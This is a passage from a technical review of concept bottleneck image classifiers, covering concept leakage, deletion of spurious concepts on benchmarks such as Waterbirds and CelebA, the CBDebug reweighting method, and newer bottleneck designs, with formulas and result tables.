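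A probe trained to predict the class from a model's concept scores can reveal whether the model's own predictions bypass those scores. Saralajew and colleagues found that a concept embedding model reached 76.9% accuracy, while a probe using only its concept scores reached 69.7%. The gap indicates that part of the model's prediction depends on information outside the scores, which a deletion can't remove.

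Swapping backgrounds tests the model's behaviour most directly. The user pastes the same bird onto water and onto land and compares the predictions. With a linear final layer, the change in the evidence for class $y$ is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} w_{y,i}\,\big[s_i(x_{\text{water}}) - s_i(x_{\text{land}})\big].$$

Each term shows how much of the remaining background effect comes through one concept. In the earlier example with three neurons, changing the background from land to water after deleting "beach" would add 0.38 to the evidence for "waterbird" over "landbird", and 0.36 of that would come through "webbed feet". The user then knows that "webbed feet" is responsible for most of the remaining effect, even though its name doesn't mention water.

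The editing itself can affect the scores, so the user should also swap one water background for another as a control. In Saralajew and colleagues' model with small image patches, blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the concept score by 0.355 more than blurring a random region, but by only 0.153 more than blurring an unrelated body part. Much of the apparent effect of blurring the right part therefore came from losing any part of the bird. Koh and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues tested models on images with altered backgrounds, but not after deleting a concept.

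A comparison with random deletions shows whether the choice of concepts mattered. The random sets should match the chosen set in size and preferably in total weight, because deleting concepts with tiny weights changes little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made this comparison in their user study. Without it, it is hard to say how much of the 0.5-point gain on ImSitu came from deleting gender-related concepts in particular.

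Finally, the user should report accuracy for every combination of class and spurious attribute, as Rao and colleagues did for their edited Waterbirds model. An average or a single fairness score can hide a loss in a small group. Tong and colleagues prefer bias amplification to gaps in accuracy because it focuses on what the model learned rather than how often it is right, but it doesn't show whether a deletion made the model worse at recognising, say, men who are nurses.

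None of these studies ran all six checks on the same deletion. The probe and the group accuracies are the easiest to add because they require only balanced images, which benchmarks such as Waterbirds already provide.

### Is some leakage worth keeping?

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage as a way to make up for missing concepts. He argues that this matters most for models whose concepts come from foundation models, such as GPT-3 and CLIP, because those concept lists are always incomplete. He trained two CBMs on CUB with only 22 concepts. The one without deliberate leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. The other, which had 500 extra unnamed units, reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the first model's.

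The leaky model also appeared to use its concepts in the same way as the non-leaky model. On average, 4.31 of its five most heavily weighted units for a species were also in the non-leaky model's top five. Two versions of the non-leaky model, trained from different random starts, shared 4.45. The leaky model's overlap was this high only because training included a penalty for errors made when every concept had its true value. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

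His formal definition of benign leakage has two conditions. Localisation means that a concept's information sits in the part of the representation that a correction changes. Sufficiency means that the rest of the representation, $R$, holds the information about the class that the concepts lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

where $X$ is the image, $Y$ the class and $C$ the true concepts.

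Sufficiency can work against deletion, because the remaining concepts no longer cover the background once "beach" is deleted. $R$ could meet the condition without the background if it identified every bird perfectly, but real features are less reliable. In data like the Waterbirds training set, the background then adds information about the class, so training for sufficiency would reward the model for keeping it. Leakage that is benign when someone corrects concepts can therefore be harmful when someone deletes one.

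Even for corrections, the two conditions aren't enough. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm in a model that meets localisation exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The conditions constrain where information is located, but not how the final layer responds when only one part of its input changes.

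Suppose a model scores "hooked beak" too high for ducks, and its unnamed units have learned to subtract the excess. If a user corrects the beak score, the units still subtract that amount, so the evidence becomes too low. The same can happen when a user deletes a concept whose errors the rest of the model has learned to offset. This may be one reason why the Post-hoc CBM with a residual path gained less from pruning.

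Verghese and colleagues also trained leaky CBMs on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts. Corrections did more harm in models with less complete concept lists. With the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the sampled correction orders, the error rose above its starting level at some point. An additional penalty on each harmful step reduced this to 51.4%. These experiments involved only corrections, so they don't show how often a deletion does harm.

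A better condition for deletion would count only information that still predicts the class when the background changes. On images where birds and backgrounds are unrelated, the background alone doesn't predict the class, so a model gains little by keeping it. Training with this condition requires images, or weights on images, that break the link between bird and background, and a user who only reads concept names doesn't have them.

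## What does retraining on the user's feedback add?

After a user deletes "beach", an ordinary refit still rewards the model for using water, because most waterbirds in the training images are on water. CBDebug, the retraining method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, gives more weight to the images that break this pattern. It uses the deleted concepts to find them, since a "beach" score still indicates which pictures show a beach, even though it is a bad reason to call a bird a waterbird.

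When students chose which concepts to delete, CBDebug raised a Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8% to 51.9%, which is still only about as good as random guessing between the two classes.

### From deleted concepts to image weights

CBDebug first collects every training image's scores on the deleted concepts. If the user deleted ten concepts, each image gets a list of ten scores, $v_i$. Nobody has to label any backgrounds to get these scores.

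It then uses permutation weighting to look for image weights that make these scores unrelated to the class. Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi developed this technique for causal inference in *Permutation Weighting* (2019), to make observational data resemble a randomised experiment, in which the people who get a treatment are like those who don't. In Waterbirds, the equivalent is a training set in which both types of bird have the same mix of backgrounds.

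CBDebug pairs each image's scores with its class $y_i$, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the classes among the images. Shuffling breaks any link between scores and class. A classifier $\eta$ learns to estimate the probability that a pair came from the shuffled set, and each image's weight is the corresponding odds:

$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i, v_i)} .$$

Since the two sets are the same size, an ideal classifier's odds are the frequency of the pair in the shuffled set divided by its frequency in the real one:

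$$u_i = \frac{p(y_i)\,p(v_i)}{p(y_i, v_i)} = \frac{p(y_i)}{p(y_i \mid v_i)} .$$

Suppose the scores recorded the background perfectly. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 waterbirds, and 74% of all its images show land, so shuffling would put about 825 waterbirds on land, compared with only 56 in the actual data. For waterbirds on land, $\eta = 825/(825+56) = 0.936$, which gives a weight of 14.7. The table compares exact weights like this one with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra obtained from one randomly chosen student's deletions.

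| Group | Images | Expected after shuffling | Exact weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 953 | 5.18 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights favour images that go against the correlation between bird and background, but not strongly enough to remove it. Without weights, 95% of waterbird images and 5% of landbird images show water. Multiplying each group's size by its weight changes these shares to 61% and 12%. Weights that removed the correlation exactly would make both 26%.

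The numbers of folds and shuffles affect the weights slightly. Enouen and Galhotra split the images into five folds so that the classifier never weights an image it trained on. They also average the weights over five shuffles, because a single shuffle can leave some correlation by chance. With ten folds instead of five, the average weight of waterbirds on land rises from 7.1 to 8.3.

### Labels from imperfect neurons

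The weights can differ from the exact ones because the deleted scores are noisy, and also because those scores may contain information about the bird. If the scores identified the class perfectly, $p(y_i \mid v_i)$ would be 1 for every image. All waterbirds would then get the same weight, whatever their background, and the reweighting would not reduce the correlation between bird and background.

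Arbour and colleagues assume that every treatment is possible for every kind of person, which rules this case out. Waterbirds-100 violates that assumption even with perfect labels, because its training set has no waterbirds on land to give more weight to.

A "beach" neuron that partly responds to gulls is a milder version of the same problem. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) states that CLIP's own spurious correlations directly cause unfaithful concept scores, so the neurons a user most wants to delete may also provide unreliable labels. Enouen and Galhotra don't report how well the deleted neurons' scores matched the true backgrounds, although Waterbirds has the labels to check this.

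### How reweighting differs from a plain refit

Reweighting the images changes how much the concepts that remain after a deletion help the final layer predict the class, including concepts the user never marked. If water no longer predicts the class in the weighted images, "lake" no longer helps, and neither does the part of "webbed feet" that responds to water.

The earlier example with two leaky bird concepts shows the effect. There, "webbed feet" was $s_1 = 0.6t + 0.5z$ and "hooked beak" was $s_2 = 0.8t - 0.2z$, with $t$ for the bird and $z$ for the background. A plain refit arrived at $5.37s_1 - 1.28s_2$, which follows the background when the two conflict. With weights that make $z$ unrelated to the class, the best evidence is $2.20t$, and the final layer can compute it as

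$$0.85\,s_1 + 2.11\,s_2 .$$

Both scores still leak as much information about the background as before, but their background parts now cancel. The final layer can therefore ignore the background even when the concept neurons are frozen, as long as the remaining scores allow this cancellation.

CBDebug's actual weights would only partly cancel the background's influence. On the scale where the bird counts for 2.20, the background counted for 2.94 in the original training data. After the reweighting in the table, it would count for about 1.22, so the bird would outweigh it when the two conflict.

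### Mixing in pictures of the spurious concept

Very large weights on a few images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images that fit the bias. It chooses them at random, with a probability that falls as the weight rises:

$$p_i = \left(\frac{u_{\max} - u_i}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma} .$$

CBDebug uses $\gamma = 2$ for every data set except ISIC. With that setting and the exact weights above, it would alter all the waterbirds on water and none of those on land. It would also alter 44% of the landbirds on water, even though these images already break the pattern. Raising $\gamma$ to 5, as Enouen and Galhotra do for ISIC, would reduce that share to 13%.

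CBDebug alters an image by picking one deleted concept at random and blending a picture of it into the original, with 75% of the original and 25% of the concept picture. The class label stays the same, so a photo of a duck on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo and still be labeled a waterbird.

The pictures come from *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 200 pictures for each of 224 concepts. Its method, DISC, blends a concept only into classes that aren't already associated with it. If beds are associated with cats, for example, DISC blends beds into photographs of dogs. CBDebug chooses at random, so the duck on a lake may get a second lake instead of bamboo, which would strengthen the bias.

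After these steps, CBDebug retrains the model on the altered, weighted images. In the Post-hoc CBM, only the final layer changes.

### Results with a Post-hoc CBM

The table gives worst-group accuracy, or AUROC for ISIC. As in the tests of deletion alone, the spreads cover six student sessions or three training runs.

| Version | Waterbirds, students | MetaShift, students | Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | MetaShift, GPT-3.5 | CelebA, GPT-3.5 | ISIC, GPT-3.5 |
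|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Plain refit | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting only | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Mixing only | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
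| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

Deletion alone lowered performance on Waterbirds, and a plain refit raised it to slightly above the original model's. The refit did not help on MetaShift. CBDebug did better than the plain refit in every column.

Results on Waterbirds varied widely across the students' sessions, but the gain over the original model is too large for that variation to explain. The mean over six sessions is 51.9%, with a standard error of about 7 points, and the gain is 26 points. The gain on MetaShift with the students' deletions is small but also fairly clear, because its spread is only 1.3 points. The students disagreed about many of the concepts, so the method apparently tolerates some inconsistency in the feedback.

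Most of the benefit on Waterbirds and CelebA came from reweighting, which alone scored slightly higher than the full method, though the differences are within the spread. In a separate test on Waterbirds, Enouen and Galhotra tried values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 10. The mean was highest, at 62.5%, when $\gamma$ was 10, where CBDebug alters the fewest images. Mixing may help more on MetaShift and ISIC, but the spreads there are also too large to be sure.

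The gain on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%, compared with 73.9% for reweighting alone. Gender predicts hair colour in CelebA, so a model that relies on it less can lose accuracy on the common groups. On Waterbirds, the students' deletions raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 73.6%, while reweighting alone raised it to 80.0%.

The ISIC results are harder to interpret. The original model scored below 50%, the accuracy of guessing, because the links are reversed in the test images. CBDebug scored 58.0%, but with a spread of 11.6 over three runs, that might not be better than guessing. Mixing alone was harmful, which suggests that blending generated pictures into medical images introduces its own problems.

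The weak starting point on Waterbirds doesn't seem specific to this experiment. Bénard and colleagues trained sparse linear CBMs on CLIP scores there, with three to ten concepts allowed per class, and got between 54.2% and 67.8% accuracy with both types of bird weighted equally.

### Did the model stop using the background?

Enouen and Galhotra conclude from the models' top concepts that CBDebug removed the dependence on spurious attributes. These are the five highest for each Waterbirds class:

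| Model | Waterbird | Landbird |
|---|---|---|
| Original | hooked seabird beak, beach, harbor, lake, gull-like body | olive crown, tree-clinging-like body, forest, olive upper tail, tree |
| Plain refit | sea, gull-like body, water, hooked seabird beak, duck-like body | olive upper tail, bamboo, green primary color, tree-clinging-like body, olive breast |
| CBDebug | duck-like body, hooked seabird beak, orange wings, orange eyes, orange nape | olive upper tail, iridescent bill, blue upper tail, olive crown, hawk-like body |

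The plain refit replaced the deleted scenery concepts with close substitutes, while CBDebug's list contains no scenery. The substitutions are to be expected, because the refit's sparse layer can draw on the whole concept list. The students had seen only the concepts the original model used, so they could not mark "water" or "bamboo" if the model had not used them.

This list is better than the plain refit's, but the neurons behind the names are frozen, so they leak as much as before. The "olive upper tail" neuron might respond to foliage. An orange nape is an odd feature for recognising gulls and ducks, so CLIP may be responding to an orange bill or to something outside the bird.

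On CelebA, two models with no gendered word among their top concepts had very different worst-group accuracies, which is a warning against judging a model by its concept names. The original model's "male face" and "female face" disappeared from the top concepts after a plain refit. The refitted model's top concepts for dark hair were "building", "counter", "ceiling", "eyebrow" and "pillar", and its worst-group accuracy was only 22.2%. CBDebug's top concepts for dark hair were hardly more sensible ("dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house"), but its worst-group accuracy was 51.3%.

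The accuracy figures also don't rule out some remaining dependence on the background. CBDebug's average accuracy on Waterbirds is about 22 points higher than its worst-group accuracy. The model could still be using the background, or it could find one type of bird hard to classify on any background. Accuracy for all four groups would distinguish these explanations, but Enouen and Galhotra report only the average and the lowest. They also report no probe for the background and no test that shows the model the same bird on different backgrounds.

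### Methods that need no concept feedback

Other methods try to find the images that break a spurious correlation without user feedback on concepts. Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug with two of them on the patch-based PIP-Net. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network, then trains again with extra weight on the images it got wrong. LfF (Learning from Failure) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to the images that are hard for the biased network. The table also includes ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that uses user feedback and penalises a network for responding to the deleted patches.

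| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original PIP-Net | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Plain retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 |
| JTT | 71.7 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 1.6 |
| LfF | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 1.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

CBDebug has the highest mean on both data sets, but its lead over LfF on MetaShift is well within the spread. Enouen and Galhotra tuned JTT and LfF by average accuracy, to keep group labels out of the comparison. This may put JTT at a disadvantage, since its published figure on Waterbirds is higher, at 86.7%. That figure is for a different network, a ResNet-50, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

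They made no such comparison for the Post-hoc CBM, but a rough one is possible because *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) used the same version of CLIP. Zhang and Ré trained an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features, and also a contrastive adapter. The adapter is a small two-layer network. Within each class, it pulls together the images that CLIP alone gets right and those it gets wrong, and it pushes them away from similar images of other classes.

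| Model on the same CLIP features | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, original | 25.8% | 8.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM, CBDebug with GPT-3.5's feedback | 58.3% | 51.3% |
| Linear classifier without concepts | 65.9% | 28.3% |
| Contrastive adapter | 86.9% | 84.6% |

On Waterbirds, the repaired CBM still did worse than an ordinary, unrepaired linear classifier. The results from Zhang and Ré's adapter show that CLIP's features contain enough information to classify most of the worst group, so the shortfall comes from the concepts, the sparsity or the training. Zhang and Ré had an advantage, though, because they chose their settings using group labels on the validation images.

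Methods that use the true background labels do better still. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, focuses training on whichever group has the highest error. It reached 90.6% in Wu and colleagues' tests. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on images balanced across the groups. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports 92.9% for DFR and 72.0% for its own concept-based model, the best of the CBMs it compares.

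The quality of the labels seems to matter a lot. When Zhang and Ré applied DFR to the CLIP features with groups inferred from CLIP's own mistakes, it reached 65.9% at best. The networks differ, so the labels don't explain all of the gap to 92.9%. Still, anyone who has true background labels should probably use them instead of concept scores, as Tong and colleagues used gender labels to debias on ImSitu.

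DISC finds spurious concepts automatically by clustering the images of each class and looking for concepts whose influence on the classifier varies between clusters. It reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, with some help from group labels. On ISIC, its AUROC of 55.1 ± 2.3 was close to CBDebug's 58.0 and much more stable.

Wu and colleagues also removed "bamboo" and "forest" from DISC's concept list to test what happens when the right words are missing. DISC picked out "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. This suggests that CBDebug users may not need to mark every word for a background to get useful labels for it.

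A user can add to these automatic methods by choosing what the model may use. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may want to keep a concept that looks spurious but will remain reliable in practice. An automatic method could remove it anyway.

### Conditions that favoured CBDebug

Enouen and Galhotra's deliberately seeded list for Waterbirds combined the 224 general concepts from Wu and colleagues with the bird attributes from CUB. They added the attributes because a model with only the general concepts would have learned only spurious ones, and the users would have deleted them all. For MetaShift, they removed "cat" and "dog" from the list.

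This gave the final layer good substitutes for the scenery and gave the users recognisable names to delete. A list that a language model writes for a new task might provide neither. If the list has no word for the background, the bottleneck model can still use the background through leaky concepts, but the user has nothing to mark and CBDebug has no scores to turn into labels.

Giving each concept a single mark for the whole task also limits retraining. Suppose a model has to recognise both birds and beaches, and a user marks "sand" as misleading about birds. CBDebug would look for weights that make sand unrelated to every class, including "beach". It would give the most weight to beaches with little visible sand and blend pictures of sand into other classes, so the retrained model would learn to ignore sand, which is the best evidence for a beach.

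## Can the bottleneck be built so that deletion works better?

Newer designs can produce concept neurons that match their names better, and some leave fewer redundant concepts in the model. Few of their developers tested deletion, and the results are mixed. A CBM with a non-linear final layer lost less accuracy after deletions than a linear one, but deletions rarely improved its accuracy. With all of these designs, if "beach" is deleted and the model is refit, it can still use an accurate "lake" neuron instead.

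### Tying concepts to image regions

VLG-CBM takes its concept labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around the parts of an image that match any given phrase. A language model writes phrases for each class, the detector looks for them in the training images, and the concept neurons learn to predict the detections from the backbone's features. A sparse final layer then learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

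Checking each phrase only in images of its own classes causes leakage, so De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every image for each phrase. With about five concepts per prediction, this version reached 69.12% accuracy on CUB, compared with 58.08% for Label-free CBM. However, they estimate that searching ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

The neurons still reproduced the detector's labels poorly. Their AUROC on CUB test images averaged 62%, where guessing gives 50%, and the worst tenth averaged 46%. A box around a beak shows the developer where the label came from, but the neuron takes features of the whole image as input and can use anything in them that predicts the label.

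CHILI, the correction that Kazmierczak and colleagues propose for CLIP's habit of scoring absent concepts highly, works on the score itself. It applies to versions of CLIP that cut an image into patches and process them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which are units that gather information from the patches. The score for image $I$ and phrase $T$ is then almost exactly a sum of contributions from every patch $i$, layer $l$ and head $h$:

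$$S(I,T) = \sum_{l,h,i} A_{i,l,h}(T) + \epsilon .$$

A smoothing filter first removes isolated spikes, which tend to carry information about the whole image rather than about their own patch. CHILI then gives each head a weight $w_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1, based on how well the patches it responds to overlap with hand-drawn or generated outlines of the concept. With $\tilde{A}$ for the smoothed contributions, the two parts are

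$$S^{\text{object}} = \sum_{l,h,i} w_{l,h}\,\tilde{A}_{i,l,h}, \qquad S^{\text{context}} = \sum_{l,h,i} (1-w_{l,h})\,\tilde{A}_{i,l,h}.$$

The CBM uses only the object part as its concept score. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this part with the same within-class comparison they used for the full score.

| Data set | AUROC, full CLIP score | AUROC, object part | CBM accuracy, full score | CBM accuracy, object part |
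|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |

CHILI lowers accuracy by less than one point, but its detection of bird parts is still close to chance. One reason may be that it gives each head a single weight for all images and concepts. If a head with a weight of 0.8 usually responds to the object but also responds to water in a corner of the picture, 80% of its response to the water stays in the object part. CHILI also needs outlines of concepts in the training images, which a developer who wanted to avoid labelling is unlikely to have.

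VLG-CBM and CHILI both appear to lack a published test of deletion.

### What a more accurate neuron can fix

A user who deletes "beach" assumes that the "beach" neuron encodes the background and not the bird. More accurate neurons make this assumption safer. In the earlier example with three neurons, the background still had an influence of 0.19 after "beach" was deleted, compared with 0.17 for the bird, because "webbed feet" also responded to water. Halving that response would reduce the background's influence to 0.10, and the model would classify the mismatched birds correctly.

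Refitting the model can remove the benefit. In the earlier case, the bird's features match the class in 90% of training images and the background matches it in 95%. A "lake" neuron that gets the background right only 80% of the time agrees with the class in 77% of images, since $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$. Its best weight is $\ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21$, less than the 2.20 for the bird. If a better detector makes the "lake" neuron perfect, its best weight rises to $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, and the refitted model follows the background whenever the two conflict.

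Improving every neuron can make a refit depend more on scenery, because accurate scenery scores, such as a high "lake" score when the image contains a lake, predict the training labels better. But the weight is then on a correctly named concept, so the user can find and delete it more easily than a trace of water in the "webbed feet" score.

### Finding the concepts first and naming them afterwards

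A language model can list concepts that the backbone cannot detect. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts generated for skin images. Two designs avoid this by using a sparse autoencoder to find concepts inside the network, then naming them.

The one that Rao and colleagues use for Discover-then-Name CBM turns a feature vector $a$ into a longer, mostly zero list $h = \text{ReLU}(W_E^\top a)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the vector as $W_D^\top h$. Training minimises

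$$\lVert W_D^\top h - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises every active unit. Ideally, each unit will come to stand for one recognisable thing, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

Rao and colleagues train the autoencoder on CLIP features of a large general collection of images. They name each unit after the English word closest to its vector in $W_D$, which represents what the unit adds to the reconstruction. They reuse the same units for every classification task and retrain only the final layer. People judged a unit's images to be less consistent when its vector was further from any word. A user should therefore look at a unit's images before deleting it by name, especially when the nearest word is a poor match.

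This is the design on which deletion clearly raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100. But general-purpose concepts can be too coarse for specialised tasks. In De Santis and colleagues' tests, the model classified 48.12% of CUB birds correctly when it used about five concepts per prediction.

Their own design, Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), starts from a network already trained on the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder finds units in the network's features.
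2. GPT-4.1 names each unit after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't. Half of the second set are the closest matches to the first, which helps to exclude names that fit both.
3. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images per concept as having it or not, 25 at a time.
4. New concept neurons learn from those labels, followed by a sparse final layer.

De Santis and colleagues include the third and fourth steps because a name is only a guess about what a unit does. The autoencoder's units already give scores, but retraining on labels makes the neuron match its name more closely. The researchers also spread the labelled images across classes, so that a neuron can't learn a concept just by recognising one class.

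The table compares accuracy at about five concepts per prediction. The VLG-CBM row is for the version that searches every image. Discover-then-Name CBM uses a different backbone, so any difference in its accuracy may not come from its concepts alone.

| Model | CUB | ISIC, 7 kinds of lesion | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
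| Discover-then-Name CBM | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.12% | 64.55% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |

M-CBM's neurons also matched their labels much better, with an average AUROC of 90% on CUB. The test labels also came from GPT-4.1, so this shows that the neurons learned to match GPT-4.1's labels, which may differ from a birdwatcher's. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for CUB's 278 concepts.

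In the one example of an edit that De Santis and colleagues give, their model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it scored "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" highly, and setting that score to zero produced the right diagnosis. This edit corrected a single image and did not test the deletion of a spurious concept. They also point out that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a neuron learned its concept as intended or through a spurious correlation. For example, if most images labelled "webbed feet" show water, M-CBM's new neuron can learn to respond to water as well.

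### Fewer concepts and coarser scores

A simple way to limit leakage is to let less through. Bénard and colleagues measured what this costs in a linear CBM with CLIP scores, by limiting the average number of concepts per class:

| Data set | 3 concepts | 5 concepts | 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| CUB | 29.4% | 44.1% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet | 27.5% | 41.2% | 62.1% |

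The limit does little harm with ten easily distinguished classes but a great deal with 200 species of bird. A short list can also leave the model with too few useful concepts after a deletion, as the poor results for sparse Post-hoc CBMs on Waterbirds suggested.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, choose a short list more carefully. They train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on a frozen backbone and then add concepts from a sparse autoencoder one at a time until a small CBM, the student, can imitate it. Let $Y_T$ be the teacher's outputs on all training images and $C$ the scores of the concepts chosen so far, with a column of ones added. A least-squares fit with weights $W$ leaves the residual

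$$R = Y_T - C W,$$

which is the part of the teacher's behaviour that the chosen concepts don't yet explain. AnyBottle takes the images with the largest residuals and finds the regions that influence the teacher but not the student. Among the concepts active in those regions, it adds the one whose scores $c_j$ over the training images give the highest value of $\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert / \lVert c_j \rVert$.

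On six image collections, the resulting lists averaged 145 concepts, and accuracy averaged 0.4 points below the teacher's. On five of the six, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole autoencoder.

The selection rule should also help with deletion. Once "beach" is on the list, another concept that tracks water explains little of the residual, so the rule usually doesn't select it. A user who deletes "beach" should then find fewer substitutes in the model than in a list of thousands. This advantage lasts only until someone reruns the selection. The teacher still uses water, so deleting "beach" increases the difference between teacher and student, and "lake" becomes a strong candidate to reduce it.

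Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that a bottleneck built this way reproduces its teacher's shortcuts. They expect a short list to make the shortcuts easier to spot, but their main experiments don't include deleting one. Their final training step may also prepare the model poorly for deletion. It drops every concept after a random point in the order of discovery, which teaches the model to predict from the first few. Deleting the third concept while keeping the fourth creates a combination that this training never produced.

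Another option is to round each score to 1 or 0, which blocks some of the cancellations described earlier. Rounding would also remove the large constant part of CLIP's scores that makes deletion risky. An image of a gull in a car park would already have a beach score of 0, so deleting "beach" would not change the evidence for a gull.

The drawbacks vary by model. Saralajew and colleagues' CUB model lost about five points of accuracy. Stammer and colleagues found that AnyBottle works with discrete scores but usually needs more concepts to reach the same accuracy, which brings back some of the leakage that the rounding removed.

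Leakage penalties are harder to apply to language-generated CBMs. Bénard and colleagues note that several methods for reducing leakage depend on labelled concepts, because a developer has to know what a score should contain before penalising the excess. If CLIP's scores are used as the labels, the penalty misses whatever CLIP confuses.

### Adding a non-linear layer

When both layers of a CBM are linear, they act as one, which is why random strings can serve as concept names. In March 2026, Tapli and colleagues proposed breaking this chain inside the concept layer. Their concept scores are

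$$s(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}\big(W_1\,\phi(x)\big),$$

trained to match the scores of an image-text model. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, replacing sensible concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, whereas it made almost no difference to a linear CBM.

The names therefore matter more, but a lot of information still leaks. The model scored 85.47% with sensible concepts, so its accuracy with random strings was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. This may be because the final layer multiplies $s(x)$ by $W_F$, and $W_F W_2$ is again a single matrix, now acting on the hidden units after the ReLU. If the remaining rows of $W_2$ still span a direction that encodes the background, a refit can recover the background from them, as it could from the backbone's features.

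The ordinary linear classifier on the same backbone scored 91.30%, about six points higher than this design. The gap would be nine points without distillation, an extra training term that rewards the CBM for matching the linear classifier's outputs. Distillation is a doubtful choice after a deletion because, on Waterbirds, a linear classifier would use the background and distillation would train the CBM to agree with it. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled CBMs need further checks for leakage, and their main experiments don't test deletion.

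### Replacing the final layer's weights with curves

Bénard and colleagues argue that a linear final layer itself invites leaky concepts. In their example, the evidence for a class depends on one concept score $s_1$ between 0 and 1. It is zero up to 0.5 and then rises as $10(s_1 - 0.5)$. A second score leaks information about the first: $s_2 = 1 - 2s_1$ below 0.5 and zero above it. The second concept has no effect of its own, yet apart from a little noise,

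$$\text{evidence} = 10 s_1 - 5 + 5 s_2 .$$

A linear layer can't change slope at 0.5, so it uses $s_2$ to account for the change. The layer explained 80% of the variation in the evidence with $s_1$ alone and 94% with both scores.

A Hoeffding CBM allows the bend directly. It fits an ensemble of small decision trees to the concept scores and rewrites the result as a Hoeffding decomposition, a sum of separate functions of the scores:

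$$f(s) = \sum_J f_J(s_J), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f_J(s_J) \mid s_I\big] = 0 \;\text{ for every } I \subsetneq J .$$

Here $J$ runs over sets of concepts. The condition allows a function of several concepts to contain only what functions of fewer concepts can't express, which makes the decomposition unique. In practice the model keeps one curve per concept and drops the curves that vary least. In the example, the model explained 99% of the variation, and the curve for $s_2$ was almost flat.

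Bénard and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the exact decomposition gives a zero curve to every concept that adds no information about the class once the others are known. To test this in practice, they gave each concept a degraded copy, made by capping its highest scores and adding noise, and counted how many of the selected concepts were copies. The table shows the results with five concepts per class. The accuracy figures come from a separate run without copies and weight every class equally.

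| Data set | Copies selected, linear | Copies selected, Hoeffding | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 0% | 57.5% | 67.7% |
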